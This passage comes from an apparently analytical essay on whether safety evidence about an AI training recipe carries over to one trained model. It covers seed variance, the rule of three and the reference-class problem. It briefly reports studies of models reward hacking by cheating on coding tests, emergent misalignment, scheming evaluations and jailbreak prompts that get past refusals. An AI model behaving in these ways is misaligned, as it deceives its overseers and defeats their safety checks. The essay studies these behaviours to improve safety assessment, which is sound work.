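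A tester with a single dataset can rarely certify even a perfect training recipe, because a recipe's failures can all fall in a few runs. Imagine a rival recipe that works perfectly unless its training data include a certain rare example, in which case the model gets everything wrong. If one dataset in ten includes that example, the rival's average risk is about 10%. Suppose the test may certify a recipe with that much risk at most 5% of the time. The tester's dataset has a 90% chance of lacking the rare example, and the rival then behaves exactly like the perfect recipe. A test that certified the perfect recipe half the time would therefore certify the rival at least 45% of the time. To certify the rival at most 5% of the time, the tester can certify the perfect recipe at most 5%/0.9 = 5.6% of the time. Retraining on subsets of the same data doesn't help, because they lack the rare example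 too. Inventing examples doesn't help if there are too many possibilities to try.

For losses that are either 0 or 1, Luo and Barber show that a crude test comes close to the limit. The tester splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, and tests each model on one new example. Testing each model on more examples would reveal little, because the rival training procedure produces only models that are either perfect or useless.

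Testing a trained model (EvaluateModel) is much easier than testing the training procedure. To certify with 95% confidence that one trained model has a risk below 10%, a tester needs to see no errors on 29 fresh examples. Certifying the training procedure takes about as many whole datasets. If the limit is one failure in 10,000, both numbers rise to about 30,000. Benchmarks with 30,000 questions are ordinary, but no developer could collect 30,000 training sets for a large model.

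A developer could split the existing data into 28 smaller training sets, but the resulting certificate would cover a training procedure that uses one twenty-eighth of the data, which would probably produce worse models. Luo and Barber prove that if the loss from a single error has no upper bound, no black-box test of algorithm risk has power above α, however much data the tester collects. They also prove similar limits for deciding which of two training procedures is better, which is what many machine-learning papers set out to do.

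### Stability does not offer a middle way

The rival recipe is contrived, and it would be natural to exclude it by assuming stability, so that no single training example matters much. Luo and Barber measure stability by removing one example from the training set and averaging the change in loss on a new input. Call this average change β. For recipes without randomness of their own, they show that

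E|R(f) − R(A)| ≤ 2nβ

Suppose there are n = 1,000,000 training examples and β is one in a billion. The typical gap between model risk and algorithm risk is then at most 0.002, so a held-out test of one model estimates both risks. This works whenever β is much smaller than 1/n.

Luo and Barber prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, if β may be as large as 2/n, the bound on power is exactly the same as with no stability assumption. With a million examples, this limit on β is only two in a million, yet the rival recipe meets it easily. Removing an example changes the recipe's behaviour only if that example is the rare one, and any given example has about a one in ten million chance of being rare. So either the models barely vary and the two questions have nearly the same answer, or black-box testing of the recipe fails for lack of data.

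Statisticians disagree about how often real methods meet the stronger condition. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, calls stability natural and says that "reasonable" procedures often have it. Luo and Barber say, in effect, that even fairly simple algorithms often vary a great deal in practice. Both could be right, since a method can be stable enough for some of the theorems Lei reviews but not for one model to represent the ensemble. Uniform stability, from the previous section, makes no exception for rare examples, so it excludes the rival recipe.

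*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that limited computing power can prevent a developer from verifying by experiment that a training procedure is stable. Call a procedure unstable if removing one training example noticeably changes its prediction on a new input more than 10% of the time. Suppose a test may wrongly certify an unstable procedure at most 5% of the time. With one full training run, the test has at most a 5.6% chance of certifying even a perfectly stable procedure. Raising that chance to nearly 100% requires about 28 runs. The proof relies on the random seed used in training. A procedure could be stable for every seed the tester has tried and unstable for others, and only more runs can make that unlikely.

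These theorems apply only to tests that must be valid for every conceivable recipe. Someone who can read a recipe's code may be able to prove properties that no amount of running it would establish. Mathematicians have done this for the stability of simple methods such as ridge regression, a regularised form of least squares. A tester could also draw stronger conclusions from the same data by assuming that real recipes do not resemble the rival, but the safety case would then have to defend that assumption.

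### Retraining with new seeds

A shortage of data limits how well a developer can test algorithm risk, because R(A) averages over training sets that the developer does not have. Many developers care about a narrower population, the models that their actual dataset could produce with different seeds. Retraining with a new seed gives an independent draw from this population and requires only more compute.

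If a developer does this and every model turns out safe, the developer faces the same kind of inference as a doctor whose operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the "rule of three" to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The previous section's limit for a test without failures, ln(1/δ)/n, gives the same result when δ = 5%, because ln(20) is almost exactly 3.

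The rule of three also applies to training runs, with n counting runs instead of examples. If n independent runs yield no unsafe model, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 3/n of runs produce an unsafe model. For fewer than about 30 runs, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is better.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper limit on the unsafe fraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
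| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Drug regulators also rely on the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some side effects look more common than they are. Ten safe models can't establish that a training procedure always produces safe ones, though it may well do so.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can recognise an unsafe model. If the safety tests catch only half of the unsafe models, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If some unsafe models pass every available test, the developer cannot put a bound on how common they are, however many runs it does.

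### A population with one observed member

A frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) is normally trained only once, so n = 1. One safe run excludes, with 95% confidence, only recipes that yield an unsafe model more than 95% of the time, and almost nobody would have proposed deploying a model from such a recipe.

Even researchers working at much smaller scales often cannot afford to repeat training runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of how to spread training across many machines, used one random seed for each configuration, although its largest models had only about 551 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It used its compute to tune the training settings instead, and it notes that other recent pretraining studies also report single runs because of the cost. If a second run is too expensive at that scale, a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model dozens of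 times to measure how often the result is unsafe.

Researchers who repeat training runs tend to do so only a few times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds for a model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline's average score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, which is evidence that typical performance is repeatable at that size. Three runs are weak evidence about rare outcomes, since an outcome that affects one run in five would be absent from all three about half the time. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) used ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. If all ten models of one size had been safe, the unsafe fraction at that size could still have been as high as 26%.

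A few runs are also too few to estimate how often an observed failure occurs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Two runs scored near 76% and the third scored 68.7%, which the paper describes as a failure in roughly one run in three. With one failure in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 91%. The third run was still useful because it showed that the recipe could fail this way.

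Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a frontier developer could repeat it many times from the same pretrained weights to measure the variation that fine-tuning adds. However, all the resulting models would share one pretraining run, so they would provide only one sample of pretraining, and they could all inherit any unusual fault from that run.

A claim about the population is therefore often harder to establish by experiment than a claim about the average performance of the one model the developer has. The actuarial argument usually appeals because an insurer can look up the death rate for a large group more easily than examine each applicant. For an AI developer, the individual is easier to study, because the developer can put millions of questions to the deployed model but has hardly any other models from the population to observe.

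So the evidence for a low unsafe fraction has to come mostly from theory or from smaller models. Theory can in principle justify fractions far below what retraining could confirm. For example, the bound in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions along which predictors can vary. If such an argument gave a figure of one in a billion, checking it by the rule of three would take three billion safe runs, so the figure would be only as credible as the argument's assumptions.

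Developers can more easily repeat a training procedure many times with smaller models. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers this approach for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers would vary features of the training process in weaker models, where scheming should be easier to catch, and look for features that make it less likely. This approach assumes that "results generalize across training settings", including to the process that produces the deployed model. If developers trained three hundred small models and none schemed, that would limit the frequency of scheming among such models to about 1%. Statistics alone would not extend that limit to the large model, and the result would be weak evidence about the large model if the small ones were not capable enough to scheme.

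## How much models trained by the same recipe differ

If models from the same recipe barely differed, one safe model would be good evidence that the others are safe. To measure the variation, researchers have trained thousands of small networks, and a few larger ones, changing only the random seed. Most of these experiments keep the dataset fixed, so they capture less variation than the full training ensemble contains. How much the models differ depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

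### Average performance

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 image classifiers at each of four training lengths, varying only the seed within each length. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Those trained longest, for 64 passes through the data, averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. The two leading methods have been less than one point apart for most of the benchmark's history, so a researcher could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

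Jordan split the test images in half to check whether the highest-scoring networks really were better. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Jordan also derived an estimate of how much model risk itself varies. Let ε_i be the share of networks that get test image i wrong, and suppose that a network's error on one image is unrelated to its errors on others. The variance of the test error between runs is then

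(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

where n is the number of test images. If the observed variance is larger, the excess comes from some networks being better than others overall. Multiplied by n/(n − 1), it is an unbiased estimate of the variance of R(f). For the longest training, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess implies that R(f) has a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of such networks have a risk 0.33 points or more away from the average of 5.58%, so the average describes nearly all of them well.

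Other conditions gave much less stable averages. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of R(f) was 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a group of 50 networks will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan could not explain why runs differ more when the test data depart from the training data. This is a problem for safety cases, because deployed models often meet inputs unlike those they were trained on.

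Some averages are also more stable than others across the same runs. The three fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* ranged in accuracy from 68.7% to 76.4%, but all produced models that reasoned in Greek, as intended. The median length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. But the models left out the requested final answer line in 3%, 10% and 41% of cases. This is a formatting fault, not a harmful act, though it would break any software that relied on that line. The consistent use of Greek is limited evidence of stability, because all three runs were at or near 100%, which left little room for variation.

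Sometimes the average result across training runs describes none of the models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports training models with eight seeds to play games in which players can cooperate or defect. In one game, six runs ended with high rewards and two with the reward of players who always defect, so the average reward lies between the two groups.

### Behaviour on particular inputs

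Networks with almost the same risk can make different mistakes. Of Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Jordan also cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. For these classifiers that would be about one image in 18, though their true accuracies typically differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

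Language models show a similar pattern. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to possible next words, using five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured similarity as

E[−KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)]

where θ and θ′ are two models drawn from the training ensemble, and the average also covers the texts they are given. The result is zero if the models always make the same predictions, and it becomes more negative as they diverge.

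Models trained with different seeds first learned how common each word is, which made their predictions very similar. When they began to use context, their predictions diverged sharply, even though they all kept getting better at predicting text. From about step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

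Models came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. If rare kinds of request behave like rare words, models trained by the same recipe will differ most on inputs that ordinary tests seldom include. But the trend with size suggests that much larger models might agree more closely than these did.

### Robustness and refusals

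Safety-relevant properties can vary a lot even when accuracy does not. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 test images, that no pixel change below a given size could alter the network's answer. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of change, the program proved this for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

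The accuracies were similar partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. This doesn't undermine the finding that equally accurate networks can differ enormously in certified robustness. However, the program had only five minutes per image, so a network may have scored low because its robustness was hard to prove, not because it lacked robustness.

The more robust digit networks stayed more robust on other images, unlike Jordan's lucky classifiers. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and found correlations of at least 0.966 between the networks' scores on the two halves. For a second set of ten networks, trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311 for some sizes of pixel change. With only 50 images in each half, some of the drop in correlation could be due to noise.

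Le and Cao warn against training several networks and choosing the one with the best certified robustness, which they regard as tuning the seed to the test. This is a good objection to claims about the recipe, but a weaker one to claims about an individual model, because a proof about one network and one image holds however the developer chose the network. The developer would still need fresh images to estimate how often such proofs succeed on other images.

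Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by an amount that varies with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another.

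Some of the gap may come from chance rather than training, because the models' responses were sampled partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents cases where a model refuses a prompt, then complies when given the same prompt again. Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance with unsafe requests for every combination of model and dataset, though the size of the increase varied.

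A much larger experiment separates the effect of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from that of the safety training that follows. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. They used 25 text collections, with three pretraining runs per collection and two separate safety-training runs per pretraining run, each with its own seed. Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across the prompts, corrected for the randomness of the answers.

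| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text collection, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run made models far more alike in what they refused than sharing a text collection did. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model from the same pretraining run did the same in 75.0% of cases, and a model from a different run on the same text did so in 60.9%. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely.

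A developer who measures variation by repeating only the later stages of training would therefore miss most of the differences in which prompts get through. Reusing the pretraining seed doesn't remove these differences. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the average correlation between models from different runs was only 0.844. Small irregularities in how graphics processors do arithmetic were apparently enough to make the models substantially different.

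The text collection affected how often a model failed to refuse more than it affected which prompts the model failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. A single model's rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its text collection. The standard deviation between the collections' averages was about the same, at 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

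### Misalignment run by run

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for it, using two seeds for each. They trained versions of each model on secure and insecure code, scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment, and compared the averages. Two models showed a statistically significant drop in alignment with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

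| Model | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The last three models did worse on average with both seeds, so their inconsistent classification is partly due to where the significance threshold fell. The inconsistency would still have affected a decision, because an evaluator who ran only the first seed would have found no significant misalignment in three models that showed it with the second.

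A statistically significant effect in a single run doesn't establish what effect the recipe has. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether models' reasoning is faithful, three runs with the same training objective each showed a statistically significant effect on a measure called behavioural dependence, but it was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

Sometimes a visible event during training explains much of the variation between runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating on the tests. Misalignment did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat, while five runs that did had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36.

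In a second recipe, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. Four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The two recipes' ranges don't overlap, so even these few runs are decent evidence that the second gives worse results on average. But its models still differed by up to 0.18, and a developer could learn more about a particular model by checking whether it had learned to cheat.

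### Do networks learn the same representations?

There is also evidence that separately trained networks have a lot in common. Simon and colleagues cite representations shared across models as one reason to expect a scientific theory of deep learning. They compare these shared representations to universal behaviour in physics, where very different materials obey the same laws near certain transitions. Huh and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that models of different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on shared "platonic representations".

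Networks can also go through the same stages of learning. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter language model, which varied the seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. All nine did worse than chance for a period on a two-way choice involving a repeated name. How far accuracy fell varied, with a low of 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. In the refusal experiment, models that shared neither a pretraining run nor a text collection still had a correlation of 0.779, so much of the pattern of refusals was common to all of them.

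How similar two networks appear depends on the measure. If one network's internal activity is a rotated copy of another's, a measure that ignores rotations would score them as identical, while a neuron-by-neuron comparison might show little similarity. Chang and colleagues cite work that uses such a rotation to transfer refusal behaviour from one architecture to another.

Measures of output have the same problem. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained language models make almost identical predictions, since both give all words nearly equal probability, but the correlation between their scores is close to zero because the scores differ from word to word only by noise. Two models that predict words only from how common they are, but favour common words to different degrees, make different predictions even though the correlation between their scores is near one.

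A high correlation can also come mostly from what all models share. Some harmful requests are easy for any model to refuse, and some ways of disguising a request work on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues estimated these common effects on a subset of their prompts and subtracted them. They then compared the correlation for pairs of models from the same pretraining run with that for pairs from different runs on the same text, and the difference had risen from 0.210 to 0.525. An auditor who wants to know how a particular model might surprise its developers is interested in what remains after the subtraction.

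### Which averages describe each model

An ensemble average is the best guide to an individual model when it measures the overall accuracy of fully trained networks on inputs like their training data. Even then, each recipe needs checking, because some fine-tuning recipes gave widely varying results. Ensemble averages are much poorer guides to an individual model's robustness, its performance on unfamiliar data, or which unsafe prompts it refuses. A plausible explanation is that training pushes every run towards a low loss, but properties that barely affect the loss can vary between runs.

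This would make rare harmful behaviour one of the least predictable properties of a model. Direct evidence is scarce because few studies look for such behaviour across many large training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset, but with only one seed each, because repeating them would have required much more computing. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports only the average of three seeds, which could hide a single bad run.

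Chang and colleagues used models with at most a billion parameters because they needed several complete pretraining runs on the same text, and larger runs would have taken much more compute. They cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours.

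## Which population a trained model belongs to

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose a population before they calculated an average. Someone judging a deployed model has to choose among many populations. For example, each model that Chang and colleagues studied belonged to one group defined by its text collection and another defined by its pretraining run, and the average failure rates of the two groups could differ by several percentage points. The reference-class problem is philosophers' name for the difficulty of choosing which group's statistics to apply to a single case.

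The logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). One of his examples was the chance that John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to 61. Englishmen of 50 and consumptives of 50 die at different rates, and Smith belongs to both groups.

### One model in four groups

Suppose a developer is about to deploy a model called Alder. Auditors have followed a sample of earlier models from each of four groups that Alder belongs to, and they know which were unsafe.

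| Group | Unsafe models in the sample | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs of Alder's recipe | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| All models from its developer | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1% to 14% |
| All models of its scale | 24 of 120 | 20% | 13% to 28% |
| All models that passed the same tests | 8 of 800 | 1% | 0.4% to 2% |

The recipe specifies the model's size, and only one developer uses it. Every model trained with the recipe therefore also belongs to the population of that developer's models and to the population of models of that size. The models that passed the tests come from many developers and recipes.

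Direct inference from these shares gives four different probabilities that Alder is unsafe (10%, 5%, 20% and 1%), though all the premises are true. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, treats such inferences as defeasible, meaning that further information can override them. If the developer's limit is 2%, Alder meets it only when the probability is taken from the group that passed the tests.

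### The narrowest class with good statistics

The classic answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Thorn's formulation, an inference from a class fails if we also know the object belongs to a subset of that class with a different share. For Alder, the recipe's 10% then overrides the developer's 5% and the scale's 20%. But the recipe's runs and the models that passed the tests only overlap, so neither group is narrower than the other. In such cases, Reichenbach advised making no judgement.

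He also did not say what counts as reliable. The recipe's figure comes from only ten runs, and an eleventh could change it a great deal. The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with this by giving each class an interval instead of a single number. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the idea with a magpie called Tweety. Suppose an observer knows that 70% to 80% of birds chirp, and that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Reichenbach's rule favours the figure for magpies, which is almost useless. Under Kyburg's rules, the observer uses the figure for birds, because nothing in the statistics suggests that magpies are different.

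*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) turned these rules into a program. Two classes agree if one class's interval lies inside the other's, and otherwise they conflict. When two classes conflict and one is a subset of the other, the subset overrides the larger class. The program looks for the most precise class that overrides every class it conflicts with.

Alder belongs to four groups. The intervals for three of them (the developer's models, models of Alder's scale and models that passed the tests) conflict with one another. None of these three groups is a subset of another, so Kyburg's rules exclude them all. The interval for the fourth group, models trained with Alder's recipe, is wide enough to contain the other three, so it conflicts with none of them. The rules therefore put the probability that Alder is unsafe between 0.3% and 45%.

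Suppose the auditors had examined 200 runs of the recipe and found 20 unsafe models. The share is still 10%, but the interval shrinks to between 6% and 15%. It no longer overlaps with the interval for models that passed the tests, and neither class can override the other. The only answer left is that Alder is unsafe with a probability between 0% and 100%, which is less informative than the answer based on fewer runs.

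Bacchus and colleagues object to this feature of Kyburg's system. In their example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease. A patient called Fred belongs to both groups, and the system gives no useful answer about him, although his doctor still has to decide what to do. Their alternative, the random-worlds method, does without reference classes. It treats every possible world consistent with what the doctor knows as equally likely, and Fred's probability of heart disease is the share of those worlds in which he develops it. The method always takes all the information into account, but Thorn notes that the results of such methods depend on how people choose to represent that information.

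Loui describes another way to combine two classes within Kyburg's system. Take pairs made up of one member from each class, and keep only the pairs in which both members are unsafe or both are safe. If the classes have shares p and q, the share of unsafe pairs among those kept is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With 10% for the recipe and 1% for the tested models, the formula gives 0.11%, well below both. It assumes that an unknown model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, so it treats even the recipe's 10% as evidence of safety. If 10% is just the average for all models, learning that Alder comes from this recipe should leave the estimate at 1%. Loui allows the combined class only where it agrees with what people know directly about the overlap.

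Thorn suggests that when two shares conflict and there is no other relevant information, it seems reasonable to place the probability somewhere between them, which would put Alder between 1% and 10%. To tell which of these answers is best, the auditors would need to know how often runs of this recipe that pass the tests turn out to be unsafe, and they have no statistics on such runs.

### Which classes may count

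The four groups considered so far are natural ones, but any collection of models that includes Alder is also a class. One such class consists of Alder and every model already known to be unsafe. Reichenbach's rule seems to recommend this class, because it is much narrower than the class of all models and its statistics are excellent, with nearly 100% of its members unsafe. But nobody should use it to judge Alder. A developer could make the same mistake in the other direction by quoting the safety record of "models we have released since March" to leave out an unsafe one released in February.

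Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock tried to exclude such classes, in effect by banning any class that joins two groups with an "or". Bacchus and colleagues reply that doctors sometimes need such a class. Tay-Sachs disease occurs in two distinct populations, and a doctor might know only how common it is in the two combined.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a test based on relevance. A property C is relevant to safety within a class A if

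P(unsafe | A and C) ≠ P(unsafe | A)

Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the broadest one that cannot be divided further in any relevant way. If runs that started on a Tuesday are unsafe as often as the rest, separating them only wastes data. But the sensor classifier's runs are not homogeneous, because those that collapsed perform much worse than the rest. The coding models that Jose and Stastny trained divide similarly into those that learned to cheat and those that did not.

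This is a useful instruction for an auditor, who should look for anything about a training run that predicts an unsafe model and divide the runs accordingly. It is harder to know when to stop dividing. Every finished model is either safe or unsafe by the safety case's standard, and the seed helps determine which, so dividing by seed may still be relevant whenever a class contains both kinds of model. Salmon allowed a weaker condition, that a class be homogeneous as far as anyone knows. An auditor can sometimes meet that condition, but the resulting probability depends on how much the auditor has discovered.

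### A class of one

Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes sets no limit on the narrowing, so a class can shrink to a single model. An auditor could start with all runs of Alder's recipe, keep only those that used the same dataset, and then only those with the same seed. Even these runs can diverge because of irregularities in the processors' arithmetic, so the auditor would have to specify those as well, which would leave only Alder in the class.

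The share of unsafe models in a class of one is always 0% or 100%, as Thorn points out. Anyone who knew which it was would not need a probability. Kyburg's intervals prevent this class from overriding all the others. Someone who does not know whether Alder is safe can say only that the share is between 0% and 100%, which does not conflict with the interval for any other class.

That solves the practical difficulty but leaves the meaning of the number unclear. Before training, "10%" could describe how often the recipe produces an unsafe model. After training, the weights are fixed, and repeating the recipe would produce other models. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, raises a similar question about two coins that someone tosses once each and then destroys. A theory assigns one a 40% chance of heads and the other 60%. These numbers would clearly affect a bet, but it is much less clear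 what they mean for the two tosses. Much the same problem arises for a frontier model, because a developer trains it only once.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether Alder has one correct probability of being unsafe, and what makes it correct. The epistemic problem is which statistics a person with limited information should use. A developer could solve the epistemic problem alone by showing that a certain choice of class leads to good decisions. Solving only the metaphysical problem might not help the developer at all, because nobody may have data for the correct class.

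Hájek argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives people any guidance, not just frequentism, which defines probability in terms of groups. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so someone has to decide which cases to list. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so someone has to decide which evidence to use. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to decide which features define the set-up. For example, "this recipe" and "this recipe with this seed" are different set-ups with different tendencies.

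Two groups avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so by saying too little. Radical subjectivists let a person hold any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, so one person may give Alder a 1% chance of being unsafe and another 90%, and neither is wrong. Some propensity theorists define the set-up as the complete state of the universe at the time, which gives a single probability that nobody could ever calculate.

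Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some description. On that view, Alder's probability of being unsafe is 10% given its recipe and 1% given its test results. These statements are compatible, just as someone can be tall for a child and short for a basketball player. That seems right, and it makes the class of one much less puzzling. But a developer must either deploy Alder or withhold it, so the epistemic problem of which probability to rely on remains.

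### What a theory of training could settle

Hubert tries to solve the metaphysical problem with physics. An ice cube in warm water melts for almost every possible arrangement of its molecules, and physicists call such behaviour typical. Hubert defines a probability as a typical long-run frequency. On this definition, a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if, for almost all initial conditions, about half of a long series of tosses come up heads. The laws of physics determine how the series would continue, so nobody has to choose a class of similar coins.

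A theory of training could support similar statements. The initial conditions would be the starting weights and the order of the data, and the theory might imply that in almost all long series of runs, 10% of the models are unsafe. The developer would then have a good reason to start with the population defined by the recipe rather than by the company's name, because the recipe produces the models. If the theory instead implied that nearly every seed leads to a safe model, the developer would have a strong argument for trusting Alder in the absence of other evidence.

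However, the developer would first have to define what counts as repeating the run. Retraining on the same data with a new seed might almost always produce a safe model, while retraining on newly collected data might not. For the coin, Hubert relies on the physical process to determine what the next toss would be. No process is going to train Alder again, so someone has to decide which parts of the run would stay the same.

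Hubert does not claim to solve the epistemic problem. Physicists often can't derive precise predictions for complicated systems from their theories, and have to rely on observed frequencies and symmetry arguments instead. He also accepts that single cases may need other interpretations of probability, such as degrees of belief. A theory of this kind would give someone judging Alder a well-founded starting point, but it wouldn't determine how far the test results should move them from it.

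### Letting a predictor choose the class

Another approach replaces the choice of class with a statistical model that predicts the outcome from everything known about each case. Deep networks might overcome the reference-class problem in some settings. Every feature in a dataset works like a condition that narrows the class, and image datasets have thousands of features per example. Having many examples makes the statistics reliable. Training by gradient descent also tends to favour simple solutions, which give little weight to irrelevant features, so the result resembles one of Salmon's homogeneous classes. Large networks often predict well, whereas in ordinary statistics a model with so many features would fit the quirks of its data and predict badly.

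This is plausible for classifying photographs. To judge Alder in the same way, a developer would need a large collection of trained models already known to be safe or unsafe, with detailed records of how each was trained and what happens inside it. Such a collection might be feasible for small networks, but not for frontier models. Fitting the existing records perfectly would not be enough either, since large networks can memorise even random labels. Two networks trained on the same records might also both predict well on average but disagree about Alder.

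Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, ask what to do about such disagreements. Let p(m) be the predicted probability that model m is unsafe, and let y(m) be 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if not. A predictor is consistent with a class S, to within a tolerance ε, if

|E[p(m) | m in S] − E[y(m) | m in S]| ≤ ε

so that its average prediction for the class is close to the share that is actually unsafe. Calibration, in its usual sense, requires this for the classes that the predictor itself creates. Of all the models to which it gives a 10% chance of being unsafe, about 10% should turn out to be. Multicalibration requires it for many classes at once, including overlapping ones. A multicalibrated predictor could be right on average about Alder's recipe, its developer, its scale and the models that passed its tests, and nobody would have to choose among the four.

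A 2018 method by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues does this by repeated correction. An analyst finds a class on which the predictor is wrong on average and shifts the predictions for that class. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

Two predictors can pass all the same checks and still disagree, so Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to create a new class. Suppose one predictor relies mostly on training records and the other on test results. Among the models for which the first predicts a much higher risk than the second, the first's predictions average 12% and the second's average 2%. Whatever the true share is, at least one of these averages must be wrong by five percentage points or more. An analyst can measure the true share in that class, correct whichever predictor is wrong, and look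 for further disagreements.

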